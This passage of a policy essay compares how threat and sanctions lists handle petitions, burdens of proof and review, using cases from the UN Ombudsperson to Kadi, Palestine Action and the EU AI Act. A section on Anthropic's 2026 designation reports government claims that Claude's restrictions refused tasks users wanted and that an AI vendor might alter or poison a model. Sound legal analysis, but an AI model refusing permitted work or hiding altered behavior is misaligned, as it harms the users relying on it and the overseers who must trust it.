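Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, became Ombudsperson in February 2022 and complained repeatedly about the terms of the job. The Ombudsperson is a consultant to the UN Secretariat, which also controls the Office's staff and travel money. There is no deputy, so nobody has clear authority to protect the staff's independence when the post is empty. The post stayed empty for almost a year after an earlier Ombudsperson left in August 2017. In a 2024 report, Malanjum acknowledged that the Secretariat had given him more say over his staff but wrote that its measures "do not truly resolve the underlying structural problems". He also reminded governments not to try to "influence or coax" him toward a particular result.

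The UN's cash shortage then made matters worse. The Office reported in March 2025 that the Secretariat had no money for travel in one case, so Malanjum had to cancel interviews with a petitioner and a character witness. The committee allowed two extra months, and the trip eventually went ahead. Slow translation delayed both the acceptance of petitions and the committee's decisions. Malanjum's contract had also become less secure because the UN could no longer guarantee funding for longer periods. On March 4, 2025, he gave notice that he would leave on October 1.

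The Office's work has continued, and a United Nations (2026) list of documents includes its further report, S/2026/573, for the period from December 16, 2025, to July 14, 2026. But the committee has had trouble filling its own posts. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) was issued in the Council president's name because the committee had no chair. The Ombudsperson's mandate lasts until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, and the Council, whose listings the Ombudsperson reviews, will decide whether to renew it. The Council has always renewed the mandate in the past fifteen years, but a petition system designed from scratch would give the designator less control over the reviewer's job.

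### The Focal Point

People on the UN's other sanctions lists, such as those for Libya, South Sudan or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have to request removal through the Focal Point for De-listing, a Secretariat office set up in 2006. For most of its history, the office did little more than forward each request to the designating state and the petitioner's own governments. The request failed unless one of those governments or a committee member recommended removal. Even then, the committee had to agree by consensus, so any one of its fifteen members could keep a name on the list without giving a reason.

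Resolution 2744, which the Council adopted in July 2024, improved this. The Focal Point can now collect information from governments, talk to the petitioner and report to the committee, and the petitioner should learn the reasons for a decision. But the Focal Point still can't make a recommendation that takes effect unless all fifteen committee members oppose it. Two men with equally weak files can therefore fare differently if one is on the Al-Qaida list and the other is on the South Sudan list. The man on the Al-Qaida list needs only one of the fifteen governments to support his removal or not oppose it, provided that nobody takes the matter to the full Council, while the man on the South Sudan list needs all fifteen to do so.

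### The People's Mojahedin

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group with a violent past, challenged its terrorist listings in several places at once. The group and most of the evidence were the same in each place, so the legal systems are unusually easy to compare.

In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2000 lets a banned organization, or anyone affected by the ban, ask the Home Secretary to lift it and appeal a refusal to a specialist tribunal. In 2006, thirty-five members of the two houses of Parliament applied on behalf of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, and the Home Secretary refused. In November 2007 the tribunal, which had seen both secret and public evidence, called the refusal "perverse" and ordered the government to ask Parliament to lift the ban. The Court of Appeal rejected the government's attempt to appeal in May 2008, and the ban ended that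 June, about two years after the application.

In the United States, only the listed organization may petition for its removal from the list of foreign terrorist organizations. The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran did so in July 2008, and the law gave the Secretary of State 180 days to answer. Secretary Condoleezza Rice refused in January 2009, just within the limit. In July 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the State Department should have let the group see and answer the unclassified evidence first. The court sent the case back but left the listing in force. In June 2012, with the case still undecided, the same court gave Secretary Hillary Clinton four months to decide and said it would strike down the listing itself if she didn't. She removed the group on September 28.

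A right to have a petition decided is worth little if the designator faces no penalty for failing to decide it. The American 180-day deadline carried no penalty for a Secretary who missed it, and after the first ruling the department acted as though it had no deadline. The deadline worked only once a court attached a penalty to it.

The British rule on standing also mattered because it let people outside the group apply. The parliamentarians who applied weren't members and had no assets frozen. If only the organization could have applied, its members would have had to come forward in a country where membership was a crime.

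Critics of such petitions can point to the same case. The group had money and influential friends, and it ran a long public campaign in America, where well-known former officials spoke at its events, many of them for fees. Clinton's department said it had considered the group's renunciation of violence and the absence of confirmed terrorist acts for more than a decade, but also its cooperation in leaving Camp Ashraf, its base in Iraq. That last consideration has more to do with American diplomacy than with whether the group was a terrorist organization. But the British tribunal reached its view on the evidence, including the government's secret material, years before the American campaign succeeded. Lobbying may explain why this group won in Washington when poorer groups wouldn't have, but it doesn't show that the listing was right.

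### When nobody will say whether you are on the list

Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist, was reporting from rebel-held Syria in 2016 when, by his account, five airstrikes narrowly missed him in under three months. He concluded that the US government had put him on a list of people to kill, and he sued for a chance to contest it. The government would neither confirm nor deny that he was on it.

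In 2018, a district judge let part of Kareem's case proceed. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and the judge dismissed the suit on that basis in 2019. In *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021), the appeals court ended the case for lack of standing instead. It reasoned that many armed forces were firing at one another in Syria, and Kareem had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him.

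The court's reasoning is hard to fault on the evidence it had, since a reporter in a war zone may well have several near misses in a summer. But any document that would have shown whether he was right was held by the government, which didn't have to produce it. To start the challenge, he needed proof that he could have got only by winning it. By contrast, the UN publishes the names on its Al-Qaida list, and a person on it automatically has standing.

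There are ways around this without publishing a secret list. An independent reviewer with security clearance could take petitions from anyone who suspects he is listed, check the list, and correct any mistake. The reviewer would give every petitioner the same reply, so none would learn whether he had been listed. That is unsatisfying, but for someone in Kareem's position it would be much better than a dismissal.

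### Petitions open to anyone

Some systems accept petitions from people who are neither on the list nor affected by it. Under the US Endangered Species Act of 1973, any interested person may ask the government to add a species to the list of endangered and threatened species or to remove one. The responsible agency, usually the Fish and Wildlife Service, should say within 90 days, if practicable, whether the petition contains substantial information. If it does, the agency must decide within twelve months of receiving the petition whether the change is warranted. A petitioner can sue over a missed deadline or a refusal.

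The comparison is imperfect because the endangered species list protects its entries, while a terrorist list punishes people, who can hire lawyers or flee the country as a species can't. But the petition procedure has two features that threat lists mostly lack. The agency has to answer outsiders who know something it doesn't, and petitions can add entries as well as remove them, so they can correct both omissions and wrongful listings. A biologist who noticed that a dangerous gene was missing from a DNA screening database would want to be able to petition for its addition at least as much as a laboratory with a delayed order would want an answer.

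An open right to petition is of limited use without a deadline for a decision, as American drug law shows. Any interested party may ask the government to move a drug to a different schedule, the category that determines how tightly the law controls it. A campaign group petitioned to reschedule cannabis in 1972. The final ruling against it came in 1994, after hearings, refusals and several appeals court cases.

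An open petition system can be flooded with requests, as the one for listing endangered species was. Between 2007 and 2010 environmental groups petitioned for more than 1,200 species, close to the number the government had listed in the previous thirty years. One petition covered 404 aquatic species. The Fish and Wildlife Service said that petitions and lawsuits over missed deadlines were taking over its listing budget. In 2011 it settled with the two most active groups. It agreed to a work plan for some 250 species that had been waiting for a decision, and one of the groups agreed to file fewer petitions. A 2016 rule then limited each petition to a single species. The process has been slow despite statutory deadlines. Emily Puckett and colleagues found in a 2016 study that species listed over four decades had waited a median of about twelve years.

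The poor quality of petitions would be a stronger objection to open petitioning than their number. Berry Brosi, a biologist, and Eric Biber, a legal scholar, tested for this problem in a 2012 paper in *Science*. They compared species whose listing had begun with a citizen's petition or lawsuit with species the agency had chosen itself. The species citizens chose were, on average, under greater biological threat. They were also more likely to stand in the way of development, which may have given the agency a reason to avoid them.

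The UN Ombudsperson has not faced such a flood, receiving five acceptable petitions in eighteen months. The rule on repeat petitions also guards against the most likely form of gaming, which is applying every year in the hope of a lucky result. Anyone may apply again, but only with additional information, and the Office sent back one repeat petition in the winter of 2024–25 because it had none. But the rule is harder on honest repeat petitioners than it should be. The committee's permanent members can see the old comprehensive report, but the designating state and the elected members may not have it, and the Office has repeatedly had to ask the committee to update its published reasons for a listing after a failed petition. The petitioner may therefore be answering an accusation that the Ombudsperson has already found partly out of date.

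A threat list should probably accept petitions from anyone with relevant evidence, with each petition limited to one entry. A quick first review would discard petitions that contain nothing new, and the rest would have to be answered by a deadline, with a penalty for missing it.

### Who still cannot ask

Even a generous right of petition usually belongs only to the person or group on the sanctions list. But a listing can also harm other people, such as a wife who can't draw on a joint account or a charity that can't pay a truck driver in a district controlled by a listed group. They may have better evidence of the listing's effects than the listed person does, but the Ombudsperson has no procedure for hearing their own complaints. Someone whose name merely resembles an entry can write to the Focal Point, which will raise the matter with governments, but this won't change the rule his bank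 uses to detect matches.

The larger gap is that petitioners cannot challenge the criterion itself. If a petitioner admits everything in his file but argues that "associated with" Al-Qaida should not cover what he did, he is asking for a change to the Security Council's resolution, which the Ombudsperson has to apply as it is. The laboratory with the harmless gene also has no way to contest the word "may" in the screening guidance.

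Some legal systems allow petitions against a general rule. The US Administrative Procedure Act gives interested persons the right to ask an agency to issue, amend or repeal one. In 1999 a group of environmental organizations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, which meant arguing that carbon dioxide legally counted as an air pollutant. The agency refused in 2003. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that the gases were air pollutants under the law and that the agency's reasons for refusing were inadequate. Outsiders can therefore change a criterion, or at least an agency's interpretation of one. But eight years passed between the petition and the ruling, and the statute exempts military and foreign affairs, where many threat definitions are found.

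The European Union's AI Act has the same gap. A developer whose model passes the computing threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. If the European Commission has designated the model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission can change the threshold, but a user, rival or academic who thinks it measures the wrong thing has no right under the Act to make the Commission answer. An official panel of scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a particular model, which helps it catch models that the threshold misses.

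There is a case for shielding criteria from petitions, since partners need some stability and a legislature has a better claim to set a criterion than an ombudsman does. A weaker right would meet most of that objection. If ten successful petitions in a row depended on the same phrase, the reviewer could be allowed to report this to the designator, who would have to reply in public. Such a pattern is hard for outsiders to notice now because the reports are confidential.

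### Removal by political decision

Governments also take names off lists when it suits them, and they can do it much faster. Ahmed al-Sharaa led Al-Nusrah Front, Al-Qaida's branch in Syria, and its successor, Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham. The UN listed him in 2013. His forces overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and he became Syria's president. The Security Council removed him and his interior minister from the list on November 6, 2025, four days before he visited the White House. The United States drafted the resolution, which passed with fourteen votes in favor and China abstaining.

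Hürriyet Daily News' *US removes Syria from state sponsors of terrorism list* reported that on August 24, 2026, Washington ended a designation of Syria that dated from December 1979 and lifted its last terrorist designation of HTS. On October 24, the UN committee removed three more men connected with Al-Nusrah (a fundraiser and two regional leaders), according to the press release in Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026). The designating state had requested all three removals, and none came through the Ombudsperson. The committee had completed reviews of the fundraiser's entry in 2020 and November 2024 and kept him on the list both times.

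The three Syrian removals in one day outnumbered those that petitioners won in the whole year to March 2025, when only Chekkouri and Dumont succeeded. There were legitimate reasons for the Syrian removals. The group had become a government that other states needed to deal with, and keeping sanctions on a country's leaders makes it harder for the country to rebuild. The threat had arguably changed, but nobody had to show that it had, and the men did not have to satisfy the Ombudsperson's test. If one of them had left the group in 2018 and opened a shop in Jordan, no state would have had a reason to hurry his removal.

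Other cases look less like judgments about a threat. *Sanctions Mid Year Update April 2026* (2026), by the human rights organization REDRESS, describes how the United States sanctioned the Brazilian judge Alexandre de Moraes, who was overseeing the criminal case against former president Jair Bolsonaro, and later sanctioned his wife and a family holding company. The United States lifted the sanctions on all three in December 2025, after relations between the two governments had warmed. REDRESS classes the October 2025 lifting of sanctions on a former president of Paraguay as improper.

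If the Brazilian sanctions were wrong in the first place, diplomacy corrected them within months, while a petition might have taken more than a year. But diplomacy would have removed a correct entry just as readily, whereas the outcome of a petition depends on facts about the petitioner.

### What petitions do to the removal rate

Nobody knows how many of the roughly 340 names on the UN list are wrong, but suppose that 100 are, and that every successful petition removes one of them. In its first three years, the Ombudsperson procedure produced about ten successful petitions a year. At that pace, about 10% of the wrong entries would be removed each year, and a wrong entry would last ten years on average. Recently there have been a little over three petitions a year, and about half have succeeded. At that pace, the removal rate is about 1.6% a year, and a wrong entry would last more than sixty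 years on average, so the person it names would usually die first. Even if every petition succeeded, the average would be about thirty years.

The decline could mean that most of the wrongly listed people who are able to apply have already done so. It could also mean that the list has become more accurate, which would be good news. To find out, someone would have to apply the Ombudsperson's standard to a random sample of entries whose subjects have never applied. Neither petitions nor diplomatic requests will produce such a sample.

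Letting the Ombudsperson open cases without a petition would help, since people could then benefit from the Office without knowing it existed. The Office completed about eleven cases a year at the start, so with money for travel and translation it could probably take on eight a year that nobody had filed. If half of those succeeded too, the removal rate in the example would rise from 1.6% to about 5.6%, and the average life of a wrong entry would fall to about eighteen years. Interviews would be harder to arrange with people who hadn't asked for one, and some people could not be found.

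## The burden of proof: who must show that something is, or still is, a threat

A petitioner who gets a hearing may find that neither side can prove much. Suppose a government accuses a man of meeting a terrorist financier in 1996. He can't show that he didn't, and the government's only witness has died. The side with the burden of proof then loses the case.

People often use "burden of proof" to cover three separate questions: who must produce evidence, how strong it must be, and how far a reviewer should defer to the designator. Deference can lower the standard of proof without openly changing it. Suppose the law requires that a threat be more likely than not, and reasonable people reading the file could put the probability anywhere from 30% to 60%. The designator says 55%. A reviewer who forms her own view may settle on 40% and remove the entry. If she asks only whether a reasonable official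 could have said 55%, she will keep it.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, which is common with old listings. Suppose the evidence clears 30% of the wrongly listed people who challenge their entries, wrongly supports the listing of 10%, and is inconclusive for the other 60%. Then 30% of these challengers win if they have to prove their case, and 90% win if the designator has to prove that they are a threat. If one in twenty wrong entries is challenged each year, a wrong entry stays on the list for an average of about 67 years under the first rule and 22 under the second. But putting the burden on the designator would also remove every real threat who brings a challenge in which the evidence is inconclusive, so the choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

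### How sure a designator should be

Let p be the probability that a candidate for listing is a real threat, C_F the cost of a wrong designation, and C_M the cost of a missed threat. Listing the candidate has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_F, because the listing is a mistake only if the candidate is harmless. Leaving the candidate off has an expected cost of pC_M. Listing is therefore the cheaper choice when pC_M is greater than (1 − p)C_F, which rearranges to:

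p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If missing a threat does as much harm as wrongly listing someone, the threshold for listing is a 50% probability that the person is a threat. If missing a threat does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 1%. A designator who lists a hundred people at exactly 1% should expect 99 of them to be harmless and one to be dangerous. On these figures, the harm done by the 99 wrong listings equals the harm avoided by listing the one dangerous person.

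This is why calling a threat existential is so powerful. If C_M is a billion times C_F, the threshold is about one in a billion. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so an official could justify almost any listing merely because the threat can't be ruled out. The calculation is correct, but the values put into it are the problem.

Wrong listings can also do enormous harm. Restricting a harmless gene could delay a vaccine, and a designator who counts remote catastrophes from failing to list should also count those from listing wrongly. C_M should also include only the harm that listing would prevent and milder measures would not. If ordinary policing would avert 90% of the loss in the 99-to-1 case and cost little itself, C_M falls to 9.9 times C_F, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. Requiring designators to consider less intrusive measures therefore has part of the same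 effect as a higher standard of proof.

Time can also raise the threshold. Suppose a wrong listing does one unit of harm in its first year, two in its second and so on, as the man's savings run out and people in his profession forget him, while the harm from missing a real threat stays at 99 units. Suppose also that he was 50% likely to be a threat when listed, and that a real threat has a one-in-five chance each year of ceasing to be one.

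| Year on the list | Harm if the listing is wrong | Threshold for keeping him | Chance he is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8% | 20% |
| 9 | 9 | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2% | 6.7% |
| 19 | 19 | 16.1% | 0.9% |

He comes off the list at the start of the tenth year with the rising threshold, but stays on it until the nineteenth with a fixed threshold of 1%.

The argument holds only if the yearly harm grows. If each year on the list does the same damage as the last, the harm already done is no reason to demand more proof for the next year. The yearly harm probably doesn't grow for some listings. A company that has stopped selling to the government, for example, may have adapted by year five. But the time the designator has had to investigate is a separate reason to demand more proof later, since thin evidence that is excusable in the first week is much less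 so after ten years.

### What Kadi had to answer

The UN put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its terrorist list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets as a result. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because nobody had told him what the evidence was, so he couldn't answer it and judges couldn't review it. The Court gave the EU up to three months to correct this. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, read his reply, and froze his assets again.

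The Court ruled on that second attempt in July 2013. It held that the authority has to show that its reasons are well founded, and that the listed person doesn't have to disprove them. The authority need not produce its whole file. One reason is enough if it is specific, supported by evidence, and sufficient by itself to justify the listing. Judges may look at secret material that the listed person can't see. If the authority produces nothing, they decide on the material they already have.

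Kadi had answered the allegations in detail, and the Commission had little to rebut his answers with beyond the UN's summary. The Court found that none of the allegations could justify the freeze, because each was either too vague or unsupported. By then he was also off the UN list, having won his removal in October 2012 through the Ombudsperson, who asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for a listing.

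The ruling made the Commission responsible for an entry it had copied without getting the evidence for it. The Commission and several governments had argued for a much lighter review, partly because Europe was carrying out a Security Council decision. Their objection was serious, since a state can hardly obey both the Council and its own judges when they disagree. If a bank or a DNA supplier were responsible for its entries in the same way, it would have to ask where they came from before acting on them.

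### Anthropic and the Department of War

Two American courts reached opposite conclusions in 2026 about whether Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was a threat to national security. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

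The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, though government lawyers later conceded that no statute let him do so.

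The Department relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the military procurement code covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of the general procurement code covers the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" the technology. Neither definition sets a minimum probability, so even a very small risk could meet it. But both statutes require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

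Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under section 4713, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on March 9. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it received the section 4713 determination, dated March 3, on March 19, so it had to start its challenge before it could read the decision.

#### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on March 26 and struck most of them down on August 27. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although the Department's regulations assign the risk assessment to its intelligence chief. The memorandum was dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

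The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't reach a model once the Department has installed it, that an installed model doesn't change by itself, and that the Department tests each new version before installing it. The government did not rebut this. It argued instead that Anthropic might poison some future version, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin pointed out that the Department decides whether to install a new version. The government's remaining claim was that the Department could no longer trust the company, largely because of how it had behaved in the press.

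Lin applied different burdens of proof to different claims. Anthropic had the burden on its claim that the designation was unreasonable and outside the statute, and the government was entitled to deference. On the free speech claim, Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the criticism, not just that it could have. The government lost on both claims. The record contained no supply chain concern from before the dispute became public, and on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had asserted that milder measures wouldn't work but hadn't discussed any. Lin left the Department free to stop using Claude and buy from someone else.

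#### The D.C. Circuit

The appeals court had seen the stakes differently from the start, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during a war. Their reasoning closely resembles the threshold formula with a small C_F and a large C_M. In June the Department reviewed its own decision and reaffirmed it.

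The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Department by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that there was "ample support" for the designation. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users wanted. The Department then became unsure whether Claude would work when needed, after a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation overseas. On due process, the majority held that the Department had told Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to respond. On free speech, it held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

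Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she thought a company that is open about its restrictions and enforces them honestly is not a supply chain risk under the statute.

#### Why the courts disagreed

The courts read some of the same events differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and that nobody had alleged malice. She also noted that an Anthropic executive's question about a military operation had led to no action, and that the company had then told the Department it had no objection. The majority in Washington took refusals and disputes like these to show that Claude might not do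 what a commander asked.

Both readings of a refusal are reasonable. It is weak evidence that a company is a saboteur, but fairly good evidence that its product may not do everything the buyer wants. Much therefore depended on which of these concerns the law addressed, and the wording of section 4713 gave the government more latitude. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats. In support of the government, the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk whatever its intentions, and that officials answerable to voters should decide how to fight wars.

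That is a good argument for changing suppliers but a weaker one for a label that also keeps the company out of other firms' military work, unless ordinary purchasing rules can't deal with subcontractors. The Department told Lin they can't, but she replied that the point wasn't in Michael's memorandum and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

Deference also mattered. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, and that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". An accusation that relies on opacity is nearly impossible to rebut, because no test can show that a large AI model has no hidden behavior. The same accusation also applies to every rival the Department might buy from.

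On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20 Morse predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The California judgment was still in effect when the appeals court ruled, so Anthropic had won under one statute and lost under the other.

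### Palestine Action

Both sides in the British litigation over Palestine Action agreed that the group met the relevant definition, whereas the two sides in the Anthropic case disagreed about whether the company did. Palestine Action damages the property of arms companies and other businesses in support of the Palestinian cause. On June 23, 2025, shortly after an incident at the Brize Norton air base, the Home Secretary announced that she would ban the group as a terrorist organization. Parliament approved, and the ban took effect on July 5. Belonging to the group or inviting support for it now carries up to 14 years in prison.

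British law counts serious damage to property as terrorism if it is meant to influence the government or intimidate the public for a political cause. Huda Ammori, a co-founder of Palestine Action, challenged the ban on the group but did not dispute that some of its actions met this definition. But the Terrorism Act allows, and does not require, the Home Secretary to ban such groups, so the judges had to decide whether this ban was lawful and proportionate.

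Three judges ruled against the ban on Palestine Action on February 13, 2026, for two reasons given in the press summary of the Divisional Court's *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). First, the Home Secretary had counted the extra police powers that a ban would bring as a point in its favor. The judges thought her own published policy, which was meant to limit her discretion, ruled this out because every ban brings those powers. Second, they found the ban disproportionate. Very few of the group's actions amounted to terrorism, prosecutors could deal with those and its other crimes under ordinary law, and the ban interfered severely with peaceful speech and assembly. The judges rejected the argument that the group should have had a chance to respond before the ban, and they kept the ban in force for the time being. *Analysing the proscription of Palestine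 Action* (Dobson, 2026) dates the order quashing it to February 25.

Five Court of Appeal judges reversed that ruling on June 15 in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026). They held that the policy did not limit what the Home Secretary could consider, and that she was entitled to count the practical benefits of a ban. The judges then reassessed whether the ban was proportionate. They accepted that it might frighten law-abiding people out of supporting the Palestinian cause. They weighed this against an escalating nationwide campaign, the use of sledgehammers with a real risk of injury, a manual that advised on avoiding detection, and attacks on defense companies that supply Ukraine and NATO. They gave weight to the Home Secretary's own assessment because she had expert advice and answered to Parliament. They also wrote a closed judgment on secret evidence, which Ammori could contest only through special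 advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent her interests.

Deference was only one reason the Court of Appeal reached a different result. The Divisional Court had also given weight to the Home Secretary's opinion, and both courts used the same four-stage proportionality test. But the Court of Appeal read the policy differently and was more pessimistic about where the campaign was heading. Still, both differences gave the minister more room for judgment, and Solicitors Journal's *Court of Appeal overturns Palestine Action proscription ruling* describes the result as "recalibrating deference" on national security. Green, in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, complains that an already broad law now comes with broad ministerial powers. Luo and Tan (2026), in *Non-Textual, Purposive Limits on Policy?*, instead criticised the February ruling, arguing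 that the Divisional Court had misread the policy.

When a criterion is broad enough, the designator can easily meet the burden of proof, and the dispute shifts to whether the listing's benefits justify its harms. Judges are usually less willing to overrule a minister on that question than on a question of fact. The listing of Palestine Action has affected many people. By June, more than 700 criminal cases connected with the group were pending in England and Wales, many of them presumably against people who had damaged nothing. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Ammori's appeal, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action founder allowed to appeal proscription in Supreme Court* (2026). It heard the case on November 4 and 5 and had not given its judgment by early December.

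### A presumption that the developer has to rebut

Unlike Kadi, the European Union's AI Act puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. The developer may argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but the classification stands if its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated".

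The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but it must give reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission "may decide" to reassess, but it does not have to. If it keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, did not change this procedure.

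This kind of presumption is easier to defend for AI models than for people. The developer knows how it trained the model and can run tests that regulators can't. A man accused of meeting a financier has no such advantage, and neither did the welfare recipients in Australia's Robodebt scheme who had to disprove debts that a computer had calculated. The classification also does less damage. It requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't take the model off the market. A low threshold makes sense because the harm from a wrong classification (C_F) is modest.

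The rule about new reasons is harder to justify. Suppose the Commission designates a model because of a benchmark score, and seven months later the developer finds that the benchmark was always faulty. Because the fault is older than the designation, the developer would have to argue that its discovery of the fault is the new reason. By then it would also have missed the time limit of about two months for going to the EU's courts. The rule does stop developers from resubmitting the same argument twice a year. A better version would also admit old facts that the developer could not reasonably have known about.

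Oddly, Article 52 lets developers request reassessment if the Commission designated their model, but not if the model passed the computing threshold and their first rebuttal failed. As training gets more efficient and stronger models appear, a model that was exceptional when its developer notified the Commission may become ordinary. The Commission can raise the threshold, but the developer can't require it to reassess the model.

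### When reviewers should defer

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, made the best-known case for deference to the executive in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They assume that a government already doing its job well can increase security only by giving up some liberty, and vice versa. They argue that in an emergency the right balance shifts toward security, and that the executive has the secret information, staff and speed to find the new balance. Judges lack all three, so although governments make mistakes, judges who intervene are unlikely to make fewer. Posner and Vermeule also doubt that officials panic more than other people do, or that emergency powers generally outlast their emergencies.

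David Cole, a law professor and civil liberties lawyer, objected that security measures often take liberty from foreigners or unpopular minorities, so voters who gain security without losing liberty have little reason to punish a government that overreaches. The political scientist Stephen Holmes questioned the idea that emergencies call for discretion. He pointed out that emergency room doctors and nurses follow strict protocols because people under pressure forget things and need someone to check. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court deferred to the army's claim that military necessity required removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Researchers later found that government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that undercut the army's claim.

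Posner and Vermeule can fairly answer that one disgraceful case doesn't show that judges do better on average, and nobody has a good count of the times deference saved lives. But they assume the executive has used its advantages, and a reviewer can often check this without military expertise. In California, Lin could see that the assessment came from the contract negotiator, that it took one business day, and that the government's account of the danger changed between two statements made a week apart in March.

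It seems reasonable for a reviewer to defer to officials more on some parts of a decision than on others. The reviewer can defer heavily on predictions, such as how an adversary would exploit a gap, and on how much risk a country should accept. There should be much less deference on whether a past event happened and whether officials considered milder measures. Kadi roughly follows this pattern. This approach would not have settled the Anthropic dispute, because the judges also disagreed about what the statutes covered, and it would have made little difference to Palestine Action, where few of the facts were in dispute.

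The case for deference also gets weaker as a listing gets older. Speed matters in the first weeks, when a financier could move his money before a hearing, but not in the tenth year. Secrecy may still matter then, but the designator has had time to find evidence that it can disclose. Even someone who accepts most of what Posner and Vermeule say about emergencies could therefore support a burden on the designator that rises with time. For a new entry, the designator might need only a reasonable basis, and the reviewer would defer to its judgment. After perhaps five years, it would have to produce evidence more recent than the original listing, and the reviewer would form her own view of that evidence. This is nearly the reverse of the AI Act's rule, under which the challenger has to bring something new.

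A burden of proof that rises over time would remove some real threats because nobody had documented their recent activities. Requiring recent evidence would make no sense for pathogens, since old evidence about them can be as good as new. The requirement suits people and organizations better, because they change. Even for them, the higher standard has no effect until someone challenges the entry or a review comes due.

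## Expiry, scheduled review and the rule for when nobody acts

Many wrong entries have nobody to challenge them. A terrorist group that has dissolved can't file a petition, and there may be nobody to petition for the removal of a harmless gene from a screening list. The default, or what happens when nobody acts, then decides whether the entry stays. On most threat lists, it does.

Legislators have tried three ways of changing this. With automatic expiry, an entry lapses on a fixed date unless the designator renews it. With compulsory review, the designator must reconsider the entry on a schedule, but the entry stays if the review is late or reaches no conclusion. With a duty to recommend, an official reports periodically on whether the definition should change, and somebody else decides whether to act. If the responsible office falls a year behind under expiry, it loses entries it wanted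 to keep, so it will try hard to stay on schedule. Under the other two arrangements, the list stays the same when the office falls behind.

### Counting the votes

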